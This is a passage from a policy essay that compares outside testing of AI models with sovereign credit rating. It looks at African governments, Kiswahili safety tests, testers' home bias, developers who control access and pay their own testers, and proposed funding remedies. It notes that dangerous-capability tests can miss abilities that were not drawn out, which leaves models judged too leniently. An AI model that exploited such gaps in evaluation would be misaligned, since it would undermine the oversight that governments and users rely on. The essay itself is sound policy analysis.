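The published language test doesn't help that ministry much either. Vij and colleagues name the two models but report the results as "Model A" and "Model B". Readers learn that one of them is up to 31 points worse in Kiswahili but can't tell which, whereas a credit rating identifies the government it grades.

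AfCRA bars governments from owning shares because it intends to rate them. African governments are mainly readers of AI tests, so a shared institute that tested foreign companies' products could take public money without that conflict, as CariCRIS took money from central banks. It would also need less of a reputation at the start than a new rating agency does, because its first readers would be the governments that set it up, not fund managers in London.

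The government could also have a conflict of interest. If it wants a developer's investment, training or free credits, it has a reason not to publish bad results about the developer's models. Kenya's declaration with Anthropic puts Kenya in this position, though it doesn't show that Kenya has withheld any results. Uhura, a test in six African languages, had a similar conflict because it assessed OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked there.

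A government can also be the one assessed. South Africa, for example, might feel that it was being judged if foreign testers evaluated a model from Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company. Such cases are rare for now.

Unlike a pension fund, which can refuse to buy a bond, a government can't easily keep its citizens away from an online chatbot. It does control what its ministries buy, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for uses such as health and defence. In the Caribbean, recognition by regulators brought CariCRIS much of its business. A rule requiring any chatbot for Kenyan tax or health services to pass a Kiswahili test could similarly bring business to a local tester.

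### Would testers favour their own companies?

Fuchs and Gehring found that rating agencies favour their home countries. The equivalent in AI would be a tester that is more lenient with its own country's companies. This bias could arise because the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of private and non-profit testers, are all in the United States and the United Kingdom, and outside testers have done little work on Chinese systems. Security rivalry could also make testers harsher on the other side's models. Either bias would matter to an African government choosing between an American and a Chinese model.

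There seems to be no study of whether AI evaluators favour models from their own country. Fuchs and Gehring were able to compare rating agencies from several countries, but there are too few results from AI evaluators in different countries on the same models. The joint tests could supply them if reviewers judged answers without knowing which model had written them. In the language test, reviewers could see the model's identity. One of the two models came from the French company Mistral, and the French institute was among the reviewers. Nothing suggests that the institute was biased, but outsiders can't check because the published results are anonymous.

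### Mistakes that nobody finds out

Defaults are too rare to settle every dispute about ratings, but they expose some mistakes, such as CariCRIS's optimism about Barbados. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities have almost no comparable events to learn from.

Suppose a tester estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. There would still be a 95 per cent chance of five years without such a catastrophe, which would make the estimate look right. If the estimate were correct, that chance would be 99.5 per cent. Five quiet years would therefore barely help distinguish the two estimates, and no one would want to wait for evidence that could.

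Scholefield and colleagues point out that the UK institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also discuss Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The first claim holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. If they didn't, they have judged it too leniently, and no default will expose the error, as one can with a credit rating.

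Everyday failures are easier to check than rare disasters. A model that gives harmful answers in Kiswahili does so often enough for researchers to count them, and users complain. An African institute that began with such tests could build a record that others can verify within months, much as GCR did with company ratings. As with GCR, the record would be little evidence of the institute's skill in judging rare disasters.

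### Working without the subject's help

A rater can judge a government largely from published figures, so it can publish an opinion even if the government refuses to meet its analysts.

Open-weight models allow something similar, because nobody needs permission to test them. The first two joint tests used only open-weight models. Most of the strongest models, however, are closed. Anyone can pay to send them questions, but the developer decides who gets access before release or can examine their internal workings, and can withdraw that access.

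Brundage and colleagues warn that testers who depend on developers to invite them back may soften their findings. Public institutes that take no money from developers have this problem too. A rating agency can keep rating a government that stops paying it, but a tester who loses access to an unreleased model can no longer assess it.

Senegal is the closest precedent, because the rating agencies and the IMF relied on the finance ministry's false accounts. A tester who sees only what a developer chooses to show is in the same position. Having several testers in different countries would not help if they all received the same material.

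*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. A rating agency does something similar when a country's data are too poor to rate. The paper also proposes that an arbitrator settle disputes over access. Both rules need a law behind them, and a Kenyan law would have little power over a developer in San Francisco unless that developer wanted the Kenyan government's business.

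### Findings that expire

AfCRA took more than nine years to go from mandate to launch. That delay was tolerable because a government's debts and income change gradually, and there will still be demand for ratings of Ghana in 2035. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, since developers change their products constantly and often tell outsiders afterwards, if at all. If a testing institute took as long to launch as AfCRA did, the models it had planned to test would no longer be in use.

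Even the joint tests are slow by this measure. The institutes finished the language test in February 2025, and the version by Vij and colleagues is dated January 2026.

An institute could avoid part of the problem by investing in resources it can reuse for each new model, such as trained reviewers, a scoring guide for Kiswahili and a stock of prompts written in Kenya about Kenyan risks. Testing each new model would then take days. The institute would have to keep some of the prompts secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Kenya already has reviewers with experience of two joint tests, which is more than AfCRA had in its first nine years.

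Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the tester examined, and should not carry over automatically to another country or group of users. By that standard, Kenya could not be sure that an American finding about an English-language assistant holds for the same assistant in Kiswahili, even if the finding is correct and recent.

### Who pays the tester

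Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI evaluation with the issuer-pays model. Before 2008, they write, a bank that did not get an AAA rating for its mortgage securities from one agency went to another. Developers now choose and often pay their outside testers, who therefore have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues compare this danger to the "rubber stamping" of company accounts before the financial crisis.

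AI testing resembles the rating of mortgage securities much more than the rating of government debt. A bank could shop around for ratings because one or two good ones were enough to sell a security. An African government that sells Eurobonds has much less choice of rater. AI developers are more like the banks, because they can choose among several small testers and most developers have no legal duty to hire any.

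Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to undergo yearly independent audits for catastrophic risk from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators inside their companies privileges like those of employees. Disputes over what those evaluators may publish began almost at once.

Two remedies would take the choice of tester away from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, modelled partly on the board that oversees American company auditors. Developers would pay into it, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the testers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. Brundage and colleagues also like insurers' incentives but recommend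 no particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid testers to sell advice to the companies they test. Dagong's fees for consulting and software illustrate the conflict of interest that such a ban would prevent, and AfCRA's plan to sell advice alongside ratings would break a similar rule for raters.

Neither remedy was designed for readers abroad. Under the fund, the developer and the body that licenses the testers would receive the full findings, and regulators would see them where action was needed. The public would get a short statement, as presumably would a ministry in Nairobi or Accra. An American administrator would have approved the scope of the test.

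The fund could still help such governments at little cost. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the money for shared methods and new testers. If the administrator spent some of it on tests in languages such as Kiswahili, the developers that profit from African users would pay for the tests without being able to choose the tester.
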